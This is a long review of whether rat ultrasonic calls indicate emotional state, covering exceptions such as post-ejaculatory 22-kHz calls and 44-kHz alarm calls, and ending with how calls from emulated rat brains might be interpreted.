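Alarm calls have weak effects on rats that hear them, and 22-kHz calls do not reliably increase listeners' startle. Bartsoen and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that rats startle more strongly while making these calls, which is direct evidence that callers are in a negative state. Because listeners don't reliably show the same increase, playback can't replace measurements on the caller.

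Learning could explain the difference. A rat that calls during a shock hears its own call while it feels pain, so it may come to fear the sound, as it would fear a tone paired with the shock. Researchers call this autoconditioning. The rat could then become afraid when it hears the same call from another rat. A rat that has never been hurt, or that stayed silent when it was, would have had no chance to learn the connection.

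In a 2010 study that Bartsoen and colleagues cite, Kim and colleagues put rats together with a frightened, calling companion. The listeners froze only if they had been through an aversive experience themselves.

This may explain why Bartsoen and colleagues found no startle effect. Their rats arrived at about 24 days old, lived in groups in enriched cages and had never been in another behavioural test. They had probably heard few alarm calls in circumstances that would teach them what the calls meant. Measuring startle during 22-kHz playback in rats with and without experience of shock would test this explanation.

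Learning may not explain the whole response, because rats might be born with some aversion to 22-kHz calls or a tendency to learn quickly that they signal danger. *Operant discrimination of emotional calls in rats* (2026) examines whether such innate links affect how rats learn to tell the two call types apart. In its "congruent" condition, 50-kHz calls are paired with a positive event and 22-kHz calls with a negative one. If the innate links are strong, this pairing should be easier to learn than the reverse. Rats can also learn to distinguish meaningless tones, so success at telling the calls apart would not in itself show that the calls have emotional meaning.

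Rat strains also differ in how they respond to 22-kHz calls. Some move less, and others run and jump. Loud playback can suppress behaviour whatever the type of call, so a strong reaction to a loud alarm call may be mostly a reaction to the volume. A rat may also respond differently when it has companions nearby or when the caller seems close.

A weak response from an inexperienced listener is therefore poor evidence that the caller is not distressed. If rats learn to fear 22-kHz calls by hearing themselves make them during shocks (autoconditioning), that would provide some support for the usual interpretation of the calls, because a rat can learn this way only if it calls when something bad is happening. But it would not show that every 22-kHz call accompanies something bad.

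### People judging rat calls

People can't hear rat ultrasound, so they have had no chance to learn what it means. In *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations* (2026), Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues tested whether people could judge the calls as positive or negative once they were made audible.

To lower the pitch, the researchers first slowed the recordings to a twentieth of their original speed. This brought 22-kHz calls down to about 1 kHz and 50-kHz calls to about 3 kHz, but it also stretched a seven-second recording to over two minutes. They then used software to shorten it back to seven seconds without raising the pitch, so listeners heard the original rhythm at a much lower pitch.

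Ten people listened to one recording of each call type and chose between fear, sadness, joy and satisfaction. All ten chose a negative emotion for the 22-kHz calls and a positive one for the 50-kHz calls. The researchers repeated the test with 19 new people and new recordings, replacing "sadness" with "concern". The new 50-kHz calls came from a rat being tickled, and the new 22-kHz calls came from a rat exposed to the smell of cat urine.

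This time, the researchers made three versions of each recording, slowed by 97%, 95% or 85%. Everyone again gave the expected answers for the 95% version. People made more mistakes with the other two versions, and more with 50-kHz calls than with 22-kHz calls. Across all versions, the estimated probability of a correct answer was 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the 95% version always came first, which may partly explain its higher score.

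Maier and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that mammals share ways of expressing emotion in sound, even when one species can't hear the other. This is possible, but the 29 participants judged only two recordings of each call type. The 50-kHz recordings each contained 30 short calls, while one 22-kHz recording contained seven long calls and the other contained four. People may have associated quick chirping with happiness and slow wailing with sadness, as they might with music.

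Answers in this experiment were scored as correct if they agreed with the standard interpretation of the calls, so the experiment could not test that interpretation. If people were following a simple rule about rhythm and length, they would probably also hear sadness in the long 22-kHz calls that male rats make after ejaculation.

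## Calls that do not fit the pattern

### 22-kHz calls after ejaculation

The calls males make after ejaculating are the oldest exception to the rule that 22-kHz calls express distress. A male starts calling about 30 seconds after he ejaculates, according to *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization*. In *Sexual Behavior* (1972), Barfield and Geyer reported that he keeps calling for about three quarters of the refractory period, the interval before he mates again.

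The period after ejaculation, when male rats call, does not seem to be a bad time for them. Cortes, Mora and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-yawning male rats are more sexually motivated* that males come to prefer a place they associate with ejaculation. A calling male usually sits still or grooms himself. In *The ultrasonic postejaculatory vocalization and postejaculatory refractory period of the male rat* (1975), Barfield and Geyer recorded slow, sleep-like brain waves during the calls. Electric shock could stimulate mating only after the calls had stopped.

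According to *A Protocol for the Non-invasive Method of Ultrasound Separation*, these 22-kHz calls reflect relaxation after a sudden drop in arousal, and anxiety inhibits them. If they expressed anxiety, more anxious males should call more. This account is a serious problem for Brudzynski's theory that every 22-kHz call expresses an aversive state.

Brudzynski replies that the male's state probably differs from that of a rat making alarm calls, but he still describes the male as withdrawn or "socially depressed". He thinks the calls keep the female away until the male has recovered. The evidence for this is mixed, because experienced females left calling males in some experiments but not in others. Males call for longer when a female is present, which suggests that the calls are at least partly a message to her. *The Sexual Motivation of Male Rats as a Tool in Animal Models* also reports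 this longer calling.

This reply may explain why the male calls, but it doesn't show that he feels bad, since a rat can want to be left alone without suffering. The preference for places linked to ejaculation doesn't show whether he feels bad either, because the mating itself may create the preference. A more informative test would put a male in a distinctive place only while he is calling, and later check whether he returns to it or avoids it.

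Sound alone may not be enough to distinguish the 22-kHz calls males make after mating from alarm calls. Brudzynski and *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences* both describe changes in pitch in the middle and final parts of the call, but *A Protocol* describes a very stable frequency. Until researchers agree on a reliable acoustic difference, they need to know whether a male has just mated before they interpret his 22-kHz calls.

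Barfield and Geyer's proposal that mated and defeated males both want to avoid contact can't explain every 22-kHz call. Rats also make long 22-kHz calls when shocked alone in a chamber, with no other rat to keep away. The same kind of call therefore seems to accompany at least two different states.

### 50-kHz calls after losing a companion

Rats often make 50-kHz calls soon after losing a companion, although they are social animals and the loss should be unpleasant. Brudzynski describes such calls from rats alone in a cage with no detectable scent of other rats. Some laboratories use a loss to get rats to call. In *Early ultrasonic vocalization deficits and related thyroarytenoid muscle pathology*, a study of a rat model of Alzheimer's disease, the experimenters put a receptive female in a male's cage, took her away after he had mounted her twice or shown clear interest, and recorded his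 calls for the next five minutes. By Paul and Mendl's definition, losing an expected reward produces a negative state.

Brudzynski explains these calls as flat contact calls. Burgdorf and colleagues found no link between flat calls and reward, so excluding flat calls from the count removes part of the problem.

Distinguishing flat calls from frequency-modulated (FM) calls doesn't fully resolve the mismatch, because separated rats make FM calls too. *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats* reports that in the playback recording of a male exploring his absent cage mate's scent, the pitch varied by an average of 32 kHz within a call, which is far too much for a flat call. Brudzynski adds that rats call more when they find more fresh scent, and that these calls are usually FM.

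A separated rat that smells its companion may expect to find it, so its FM calls could reflect pleasant anticipation of a reunion. Burke, Markovina and colleagues (2021), in *Rat 50 kHz Trill Calls*, recorded young males waiting for either a play partner or food over seven days of testing. Rats expecting a partner made more 50-kHz calls, particularly trills, but rats expecting food did not call significantly more. Anticipation is therefore a reasonable explanation, but it could be used to explain away almost any 50-kHz call made after a loss. Testing it requires a separate measure of how the rat feels, such as the affective bias test.

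Some evidence also suggests that the calls of separated rats work as messages. *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats* used the scent recording because earlier playback of calls from tickled rats, or from rats in an empty cage, had little or no effect on listeners. If listeners were responding to the caller's pleasure, calls from tickling should attract them at least as well as the scent recording.

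Flat calls can also increase in pleasant situations. Cortes and colleagues compared ordinary Sprague-Dawley males with two lines bred for how often they yawned, using eight males of each. When a receptive female could approach but not touch them, flat calls rose from 9 to 26 per male in one bred line and from 21 to 42 in the other. The rise in ordinary rats, from 6 to 13, was not significant. These figures need confirmation. The researchers classed the flat and FM calls as 50-kHz calls but reported an average peak pitch of only 25 to 31 kHz, and the degrees of freedom for their paired tests do not match groups of eight.

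### 50-kHz calls in fights

A rat under attack may also make 50-kHz calls. Brudzynski says these calls come mostly from the attacker, but he also cites experiments in which the intruder made mostly 50-kHz calls until it lost, then switched to 22-kHz calls. When a wire mesh kept the two rats apart, the intruder again made most of the calls. The intruder's 50-kHz calls are hard to reconcile with the idea that such calls always express pleasure, because the intruder would have to enjoy the fight until it lost.

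Part of the answer may be that many of these calls are flat. The calls may also calm an opponent. Brudzynski suggests that 50-kHz calls do this in play, where they may prevent a game from becoming a fight, and that the 22-kHz calls of defeated rats do it too. But when experimenters surgically silenced rats, their opponents did not attack them more. This is evidence against a strong calming effect, although the operation removed every type of call and so can't show what any one type does.

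Nobody has systematically recorded which calls accompany each part of a fight, such as threatening, boxing, chasing and submitting. Until someone does, a 50-kHz call during a fight is poor evidence of how the caller feels.

### 22-kHz calls during gentle handling

Some rats make 22-kHz calls when an unfamiliar person handles them gently. The person causes no injury and presents no obvious threat, so these calls look like false alarms. *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats* lists handling as a trigger alongside predators and foot shock.

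The usual defence is that the handling seems gentle only to the person. A rat that doesn't know the person may react to being picked up as if a predator had caught it. Some evidence fits this. In *Novel 31-kHz calls emitted by female Lewis rats during social isolation*, rats that had formed a bond with an experimenter made many calls near 50 kHz when that person stroked them. Brudzynski reports that rats that refuse to play with a human hand make few 50-kHz calls and even some 22-kHz calls at the start of a session.

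Mild touch sets off 22-kHz calls in only a few rats. In *Sex Differences in Behavior and Learning Abilities in Adult Rats*, 2 of 24 males made the calls during a test of sensitivity to touch and continued until it ended, while none of the females did. These two males may have found the test much worse than the others did, or they may have been more vocal.

This exception is only weak evidence against the usual interpretation of 22-kHz calls, because the assumption that rats like being handled may be wrong. Researchers could test whether rats avoid a place where a stranger has handled them, and whether the avoidance and the calls decrease together as the person becomes familiar.

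### Long calls near 44 kHz

*Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning* (2024), by Olszyński, Filipkowski and colleagues, describes calls that resembled alarm calls in every way except pitch. They were long and nearly flat, but they were above 32 kHz, the usual cutoff for classifying calls as 50-kHz calls. Sorting the recordings by pitch alone would therefore have scored some of the most frightened rats as having positive affect.

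The researchers analysed 140,149 calls from 218 male rats, including controls that received no shocks. They defined a 44-kHz call as one that lasted more than 150 milliseconds and was loudest at a pitch above 32 kHz. They found 10,445 of these calls, or 7.5% of the total, with an average pitch of 42 kHz. Control rats made almost none. Among the rats that received shocks, 53 of 84 Wistars made the calls, compared with 6 of 49 from a strain with high blood pressure.

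The 44-kHz calls became more common as the shocks continued. In 46 Wistar rats that received ten shocks, they made up 1% of calls after the first shock, 9% after the fifth and 19% after the ninth. Thirty-two of these rats made 44-kHz calls, and all 32 also made long 22-kHz calls. In three rats, 44-kHz calls almost completely replaced the long 22-kHz calls during at least one interval between shocks.

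The rats' behaviour also suggests that 44-kHz calls accompany an aversive state. The 21 rats with enough data froze for 50% of the time in ten-second periods with only 44-kHz calls, 40% in periods with only 22-kHz calls and 9% before the first shock. The difference between the two call types was not significant (p = 0.19), so there is no good evidence that a rat making the higher call is more afraid.

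Some calls jumped between the two pitches partway through, and the higher pitch was usually about 1.5 times the lower one. In Håkansson and colleagues' model of the larynx, a whistle that jumps from its second mode to its third would rise in pitch by a factor of exactly 1.5 if the air jet stayed the same. Nobody has shown that this happens in 44-kHz calls. If it does, the rise in pitch may be partly mechanical and need not reflect a new emotion.

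Olszyński and colleagues suggest that repeated shocks increased the rats' arousal without making their state any less negative. This fits the tendency of mammals to call at a higher pitch when more aroused. The researchers doubt that the pitch rose because tired rats were losing control of their voices, since the 44-kHz calls stayed loud while the 22-kHz calls became quieter. Measuring a rat's heart rate during both types of call would help test whether arousal explains the difference.

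### A new type of call or a higher alarm call

The researchers used two computer methods to test whether the 44-kHz calls formed a separate group. The first, which used only pitch and duration, found a cluster of 5,646 calls centred near 44 kHz and put most of the other calls in a second cluster. The second also used the shape of each call and again separated flat 44-kHz calls from 22-kHz calls.

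In the published peer review, one reviewer objected that the first method was circular, because the researchers had defined the calls by pitch and duration and an algorithm that sorted by pitch and duration would therefore find them. The researchers replied that the same algorithm had not separated 22-kHz calls from 50-kHz calls, even though pitch and duration define those too. But a method that misses the best-established division between rat calls is a poor guide to what counts as a type. The clusters were also poorly separated, with a silhouette coefficient of only 0.2 on a scale from -1 to 1. The second method used only rats that had made more than 30 of the calls, which made a separate group easier to find.

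The reviewer thought that aversive calls sometimes occur at higher pitches simply through normal variation. The reviewer also criticized the use of only male rats and found little support for the claim that the calls signal a more intense negative state. In response, the researchers added the word "male" to the title and cited evidence that rats freeze more and form more lasting fear memories after five to ten shocks than after one or two. This evidence makes the claim more plausible, but it concerns the effects of the shocks rather than the calls.

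The team also played the calls to rats that had not been through fear conditioning. Their heart rate fell during both the 22-kHz and 44-kHz calls and rose after the 50-kHz calls. They called more in response to the 44-kHz recording than to the 22-kHz one, but less than to the 50-kHz one, and the difference between the 44-kHz and 22-kHz responses was not significant (p = 0.27). The heart-rate result suggests that rats do not judge a call by pitch alone. But the same 16 rats heard both the 22-kHz and 44-kHz calls, so one recording may have influenced the response to the other. A different 13 rats heard the 50-kHz calls.

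Independent evidence on 44-kHz calls is limited. Gonzalez-Palomares, Boulanger-Bertolus and colleagues searched older recordings of 20 rats that had each received ten shocks (*Amplitude modulation pattern of rat distress vocalisations during fear conditioning*, 2023). They found 43 calls that met similar criteria, mostly from late in the session, compared with 3,353 long 22-kHz calls. The 43 calls averaged only 37 kHz, so many were barely above the search's 35-kHz minimum. The pitch of ordinary 22-kHz calls also rose over the session in both laboratories. These results support the finding that alarm calls can become higher as shocks continue, but not the stronger claim that 44-kHz calls are a distinct type. As of October 2026, no full replication or equivalent experiment in females appears to have been published.

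Researchers can avoid mistaking these calls for signs of pleasure by checking their length and shape, so whether the calls are a new type or just high-pitched alarm calls matters little for measuring affect.

Calls near 30 kHz are harder to interpret. In *Novel 31-kHz calls*, female rats called at about 31 kHz when they were isolated or when another rat received better treatment, but most of their calls after air puffs were below 26 kHz. Brudzynski describes calls between 23 and 45 kHz from males that could not reach a female behind a barrier, and attributes them to frustration. Lupfer and colleagues think calls near 30 kHz may instead indicate excitement.

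### Frightened rats that do not call

Some rats make no alarm calls even when they receive repeated shocks. In *Sounding the Alarm*, Laine, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) gave 67 male and 67 female rats seven foot shocks, each at the end of a 30-second tone. They counted a call as an alarm call if it lasted at least 70 milliseconds, had a main pitch of 30 kHz or lower and varied in pitch by no more than 10 kHz.

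| Strength of shock | Males that made alarm calls | Females that made alarm calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliamps | 12 of 21 (57%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 0.5 milliamps | 26 of 33 (79%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| 1 milliamp | 12 of 13 (92%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| All strengths | 50 of 67 (75%) | 37 of 67 (55%) |

Silent males also froze much less than males that called, while females froze about equally whether or not they called. The result in males might suggest that silent rats were less afraid, but the result in females does not support this.

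The contrast was sharper when Laine and colleagues retested 20 males and 20 females. One day after the shocks, the rats heard the tone 20 times without any shock, so they could learn that it was now safe. The next day, they heard it three more times. That day, 12 males but only 3 females made alarm calls, although the females froze more than the males (p = 0.009). Which sex seemed more afraid therefore depended on whether fear was measured by calls or by freezing. These 40 rats had earlier undergone brain surgery and drug injections for another project, but Laine and colleagues found no sign that this had changed their calling during the original shocks.

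The size of the sex difference varies across other experiments. In *Fear Extinction and Predictive Trait-Like Inter-Individual Differences in Rats*, 63% of males and 16% of females made 22-kHz calls while learning to fear a tone, even though both sexes kept still for equally long. In *Sex Differences in Behavior and Learning Abilities*, about half of each sex called while learning to avoid a shock (11 of 21 males and 5 of 9 females), although the males spent more time calling. The 14 females in *Individual Differences in Conditioned Fear and Extinction in Female Rats* made very few 22-kHz calls during fear learning but many 50-kHz calls, so comparing the two totals alone would suggest positive affect.

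Part of the variation may come from stable differences in how much individual rats call. Laine and colleagues found that rats that called a lot on one day tended to do so on later days. Females that made alarm calls had also made more 50-kHz calls before the first shock. If some rats are generally quiet, their silence during a shock is better evidence of their temperament than of how afraid they are.

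Rats also made fewer alarm calls, and typically needed one more shock before they started calling, when the shocks came at least a minute after the tone instead of at the end of it. A shock without warning is presumably at least as unpleasant as one that a tone predicts, so the delay in calling probably doesn't mean the rats minded these shocks less.

### Fewer calls when a shock is about to come

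Gonzalez-Palomares and colleagues found that rats made the fewest alarm calls while smelling an odour they had learned to fear. Each trial began with 30 seconds of normal air, followed by 20 or 30 seconds of peppermint odour that ended with a shock. If alarm calls tracked fear from moment to moment, they should have been most frequent during the odour, when the rats expected an imminent shock.

The published totals are 1,300 long 22-kHz calls before the odour, 606 during it and 1,447 in the 30 seconds after the shock. Adjusted for the length of each period, these totals equal about 22, 12 and 24 calls a minute per rat. The call rate fell by more than 40% when the odour appeared.

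The rats may have called less because they were sniffing. They breathed faster during the odour than before it, and a rat cannot make a one-second call while taking several breaths a second. Or they may have stayed quiet because that is safer when danger is very close. Neither explanation requires the rats to have become less afraid. Repeating the comparison with a tone would help test the sniffing explanation, since a rat has less reason to sniff at a tone.

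The calls that remained became longer and quieter, and their loudness fluctuated more strongly at rates of up to about 100 times a second. Similar fluctuations make human screams sound rough. Gonzalez-Palomares and colleagues suggest that this roughness might reveal fear that counting calls would miss. However, they built their measure from 50 calls chosen by hand, and other laboratories would need to test it on new rats.

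### Why silence says so little

None of the 25 rats that Laine and colleagues exposed to the chamber and tones without shocks made an alarm call, so an alarm call in that chamber was strong evidence that the rat had received a shock. Silence was much weaker evidence that a rat had not received one.

Among shocked females, 45% made no alarm calls during the whole session. So if a female was equally likely to have been in the shock group or the group without shocks, and an observer knows only that she stayed silent throughout, there is a 31% chance that she received shocks. For a male, the chance is 20%. Silence in a short recording would be even weaker evidence that a rat was not shocked, since rats that do call are often quiet for long periods.

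Rats can still be afraid when they are not calling. In Olszyński and colleagues' experiment, the 41 rats that made long 22-kHz calls froze for 40% of the time in ten-second periods without calls, compared with 6% before the first shock. Rats in pain also often make no long 22-kHz calls.

A rat's silence does not show that it feels no pleasure. Young rats waiting for food did not call significantly more in Burke and colleagues' experiment, and morphine reduces calling at doses that rats find rewarding. A recording alone cannot show whether a rat is silent because it feels nothing strongly, has no other rat to call to, is breathing too fast or too slowly, or rarely calls at all.

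### A narrower rule

Classifying calls by length and shape as well as pitch resolves several of the exceptions. It keeps 44-kHz alarm calls out of the count of positive calls and distinguishes trills from the flat calls common in fights and after separation. Handling by strangers may not be an exception if rats dislike it.

Other exceptions make more sense if the calls are partly messages. Flat calls may help separated rats find each other, and a male may call after mating to keep the female away. But this explanation should also be considered where the standard one works. If a rat can call to influence another rat whatever its own state, it could do so during play or threat too. The case for a link with affect in those situations therefore depends on separate evidence from choices, drugs and behaviour.

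No acoustic rule yet reliably accounts for the calls after ejaculation, the FM calls of separated rats or the silence of frightened rats. To interpret these cases, an observer also needs to know the situation and how the individual rat usually calls.

| What the rat does | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|
| Makes long, flat calls of over 300 milliseconds, near 22 or 44 kHz | Its state is probably negative, unless it is a male that has just ejaculated |
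| Makes more trills than usual during play or tickling, or while waiting for a partner | Its state is probably positive, though it may be anticipating a reward rather than enjoying one |
| Makes flat 50-kHz calls | Little about whether it feels good or bad |
| Makes short calls below 32 kHz, or calls near 30 kHz of any length | Little, without another measure |
| Makes no calls | Almost nothing, unless it reliably calls in the same situation |

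The evidence for the entry on 44-kHz calls comes almost entirely from males in fear conditioning. The entry on trills is also less certain than it looks, because many of the best experiments, including the one that linked calls to choices after tickling, reported the total number of 50-kHz calls without counting trills separately.

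## Whether an emulated rat brain's motor output could be read the same way

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. An emulated rat might therefore produce the motor commands for calls, and an observer could try to read affect from them. Sandberg (2014) gives a reason to want such a measure in *Ethics of brain emulations*. He considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. This argument concerns the impulse of the person pinching. Because the emulated mouse could not describe its state in words, finding out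 whether the pinch hurts it would take some other measure of that state.

The case for using calls has to be based on experiments on living rats and simulations of other animals. The arguments about how an emulation's calls might work are inferences from that evidence unless a source is named.

### What researchers have emulated so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer.

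By this standard, nobody appears to have emulated a rat or a mouse. Work on fruit flies is much further along, because researchers have complete fly connectomes, maps of the neurons and the connections between them. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned one such map into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons and put it in a simulated body without training it. One fixed rule converted odours and looming objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and another converted the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. After the researchers shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, it reached 18%.

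The startup Eon Systems has also claimed to have emulated a fly's brain in a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released its brain model but not the link to the body. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

Existing rodent models reproduce part of the brain or the movements of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the Blue Brain Project's model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat touch cortex, whose builders inferred most of the wiring from the cells' shapes and positions. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that a larger model of the mouse cortex runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) built a realistic virtual rat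 body and controlled it with an artificial neural network.

| Model | Size of the network | Body | Vocal circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain and nerve cord (Minnick and colleagues) | 172,433 neurons | Simulated fly | None |
| Rat touch cortex (Blue Brain Project) | 4.2 million neurons | None | None |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku) | Nearly 10 million neurons | None | None |
| Virtual rodent (Aldarondo and colleagues) | Artificial units, not modelled on a mapped rat brain | Simulated rat | None |

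Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, review neural controllers in simulated bodies, and the rodent models they list simulate movement. Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026), in *Mus siliconus*, propose a simulated mouse with bones, muscles, tendons and a sense of touch, but its main components do not include a voice. Some of the missing parts exist separately, such as Håkansson and colleagues' model of how muscles control the rat's whistle.

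A model could count as a whole brain and still be unable to produce calls. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the neurons. By their figures, an adult mouse has 63 to 70 million neurons, with about 52 million in the cerebellum, 8.6 million in the neocortex and 7.2 million in the olfactory bulb. A model of those three regions would pass, although it would lack the midbrain and hindbrain circuits that produce calls. A later version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. That excludes the three-region model, but perhaps not one that omits only a few small vocal regions.

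Dopamine is also likely to be left out. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most models omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and the later version's minimum requirements for an emulation do not mention them. An emulation could therefore meet those requirements and still lack the dopamine system that connects FM calls to reward.

Researchers may be able to map the wiring sooner than people expected. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. A rat's brain has about 200 million neurons, roughly three times as many as a mouse's.

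### A whole brain with a simulated body

An emulated rat with lungs, a larynx and skin could make calls that an observer would classify by length and shape, just like a living rat's. The larynx would need a model of the air jet that makes the whistle. Wang-Chen and Ramdya say that fluids remain hard to simulate, though they are discussing swimming and flight. Håkansson and colleagues' formula for the whistle's pitch might be accurate enough for this purpose.

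Mistakes in the link between brain and body could change what a behaviour means. In Minnick and colleagues' fly model, activating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side of the brain increased the drive to the legs on that side. A living fly turns towards the side of the active neuron, but the rule that converted motor activity into steps made the simulated fly turn away. A similar mistake in a simulated larynx could make play calls long and flat, and an observer who heard only the sound would take them for alarm calls.

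Engineers could avoid such mistakes by training the link until the behaviour looks right, but that creates a worse problem. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual animal walked very much like a fly, although a worm's brain contains no instructions for walking. An emulated rat with a trained larynx might likewise produce perfect trills that depended little on its brain. To check, researchers could attach the same larynx to a shuffled version of the brain. If tickling still produced trills, then trills would not be evidence about the original brain's state.

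The emulation would also need a suitable environment and body chemistry. Rats call more with a companion, and tickling an emulated rat would require a simulated hand and skin that registers touch. Hormones also affect calling, since castrated males make fewer alarm calls but freeze no less. An emulated rat alone in an empty box might rarely call, and its silence would be very weak evidence about how it felt.

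### A whole brain without a larynx

Researchers might not need to simulate a larynx if they could read the commands to its muscles. Physiologists already read such commands in paralysed animals by recording fictive vocalizations, the nerve signals that would normally produce a call.

In an emulated rat, the commands would come from the motor neurons for the larynx and the breathing muscles. A long alarm call should appear as a steady command to the larynx during one slow breath out. A trill should appear as a rapid series of commands, matching the muscle contractions that Riede recorded. To identify calls reliably, researchers would first have to record muscle activity and sound together in many living rats, work out which patterns go with which calls, and test those matches on calls they had not used.

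Reading calls from motor output would lose some information, because muscle commands do not fully determine a call's pitch. Trills should be easiest to recover because they have a distinctive muscle pattern, which would help in using the calls to measure affect.

However, a brain without a body may not send normal commands. When Minnick and colleagues replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2% of the odour sources. Finding an odour probably depends more on the senses than calling does, but a rat calls while breathing out, and its breathing responds to signals from the lungs and blood. An emulation without a body would need artificial versions of those signals, and it should probably also hear the calls it is trying to make, as living rats do.

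### A model of the cortex alone

The Blue Brain and Fugaku models have no vocal output because they lack the periaqueductal grey and the hindbrain neurons that control the larynx. The absence of calls from these models is therefore not evidence about affect.

Researchers could look for signs of affect in cortical activity instead. The Blue Brain model covers touch cortex outside the whisker area, so simulated touch might produce firing like the firing Ishiyama and Brecht recorded during tickling. But this firing may represent the touch rather than the pleasure. The prefrontal rhythms that Burgdorf and Moskal linked to the two types of call are a more direct candidate sign of affect, if other laboratories confirm them. In a model of the cortex alone, however, those rhythms might have different causes, because modellers have to invent the input that normally comes from the rest of the brain.

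Panksepp and LeDoux would probably disagree about how much it matters that a cortical model can't produce calls. If feelings arise below the cortex, as Panksepp thought, the model lacks both the feelings and the calls. If feelings depend mainly on the cortex, as LeDoux thinks, the model might contain much of what feeling requires but have no way to call.

### A network trained to imitate rats

Aldarondo and colleagues' virtual rodent is a simulated rat body controlled by an artificial neural network rather than a rat's brain. In an earlier conference abstract, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2022) describe tracking the poses of real rats in three dimensions and training the network to imitate their behaviour. Poses include no sound, so the virtual rodent does not call. A later version could also learn from recordings of calls, and it would then trill when tickled because the rats in the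 recordings did.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch named this difficulty the gaming problem in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. They were writing about language models, which learn from huge amounts of human text. That text includes people's descriptions of their feelings, so a model can produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. "Gaming" here doesn't require an intention to deceive.

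A trill is evidence of pleasure only if it is more likely when the animal is pleased than when it is not. A network trained to trill whenever a rat would have trilled is equally likely to trill whether or not it feels anything, so its trills are evidence only that the training worked.

A network trained to imitate behavior can still develop activity that resembles a real brain's. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviors* (2024), the network's activity predicted activity in the rats' motor cortex and part of the striatum better than any feature of their movements did. Aldarondo and colleagues take this to mean that these regions perform inverse dynamics, or work out the forces needed for a desired movement. A network trained on calls might similarly reproduce how a rat controls its larynx without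 capturing why the rat is calling.

Such a network would also be hard to test in the ways researchers have tested rats. It has no dopamine receptors to block, and its "reward" during training was a score for matching the recorded rats, so a network that seemed to seek tickling might be doing so only because those rats approached the hand.

The gaming problem could also affect a true emulation, because its builders will probably have to adjust it. When Minnick and colleagues ran their fly network exactly as mapped, an odour activated 68% of the cells in one brain region, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. They brought the figure close to the normal range by weakening one class of connections to 15% of its original strength. Emulating a rat would take far more adjustments, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different settings can give similar outputs. If the builders kept adjusting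 a rat emulation until its calls sounded right, they would be training it to imitate calls. They should set it up using other data and keep the calls for testing.

### Measuring calls in simulated time

An emulation need not run at the speed of a living brain. At ten times real speed, a 40-millisecond call lasts 4 milliseconds on a clock outside the computer. If the program sent the sound to a loudspeaker at that speed, a 50-kHz call would come out at 500 kHz. For an emulation running at s times real speed:

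outside duration = simulated duration / s

outside pitch = simulated pitch × s

Pitch and duration must therefore be measured in simulated time, or the two main types of call could be confused. In an emulation running at ten times real speed, a one-second alarm call lasts 100 milliseconds of outside time, a normal length for a 50-kHz call. Conversely, at 0.4 times real speed, a flat 55-kHz call of 130 milliseconds becomes a 22-kHz sound of 325 milliseconds, which fits the usual description of an alarm call. Early emulations are more likely to run too slowly than too fast, since Zanichelli and colleagues say that simulating a mammal-sized brain in real time already strains computers.

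Call rates need the same correction. If an emulated rat makes 100 calls per simulated minute but runs at ten times real speed, an observer using an ordinary clock would count 1,000 calls a minute. The stimulus also has to match the emulation's speed. If a person tickled the fast emulation through a motion-tracking glove, the rat would feel a hand moving at a tenth of its normal speed, which might be closer to the light touch that rats seem to dislike than to play.

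The sound would need a separate calculation. Many models of spiking neurons update 10,000 times per simulated second, but representing a 50-kHz wave takes at least 100,000 updates per simulated second. The emulated brain would supply muscle commands, and a model of the larynx would calculate the pitch from them.

### Repeating the validation tests

Most of the tests that link calls to affect in living rats could be repeated in an emulation with a body, and some would work better there. For example, researchers could extend Burgdorf and colleagues' map of brain stimulation to thousands of sites outside the reward regions, and count every call while the emulated rat pressed a lever.

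Copying an emulated rat would help even more. The link between calls and choices in tickled rats came from comparing different animals. Researchers could instead save an emulated rat's state, start many copies from it, and tickle each one differently. Every copy would begin with the same temperament and history.

| Test | Result that would count against reading the calls as valence |
|---|---|
| Stimulate many brain sites and let the rat control the current with a lever | It makes 50-kHz calls at many sites where it ignores the current or turns it off |
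| Tickle copies by different amounts, then give each an affective bias test | Copies that trill more do not show a stronger preference for the material they learned about after tickling |
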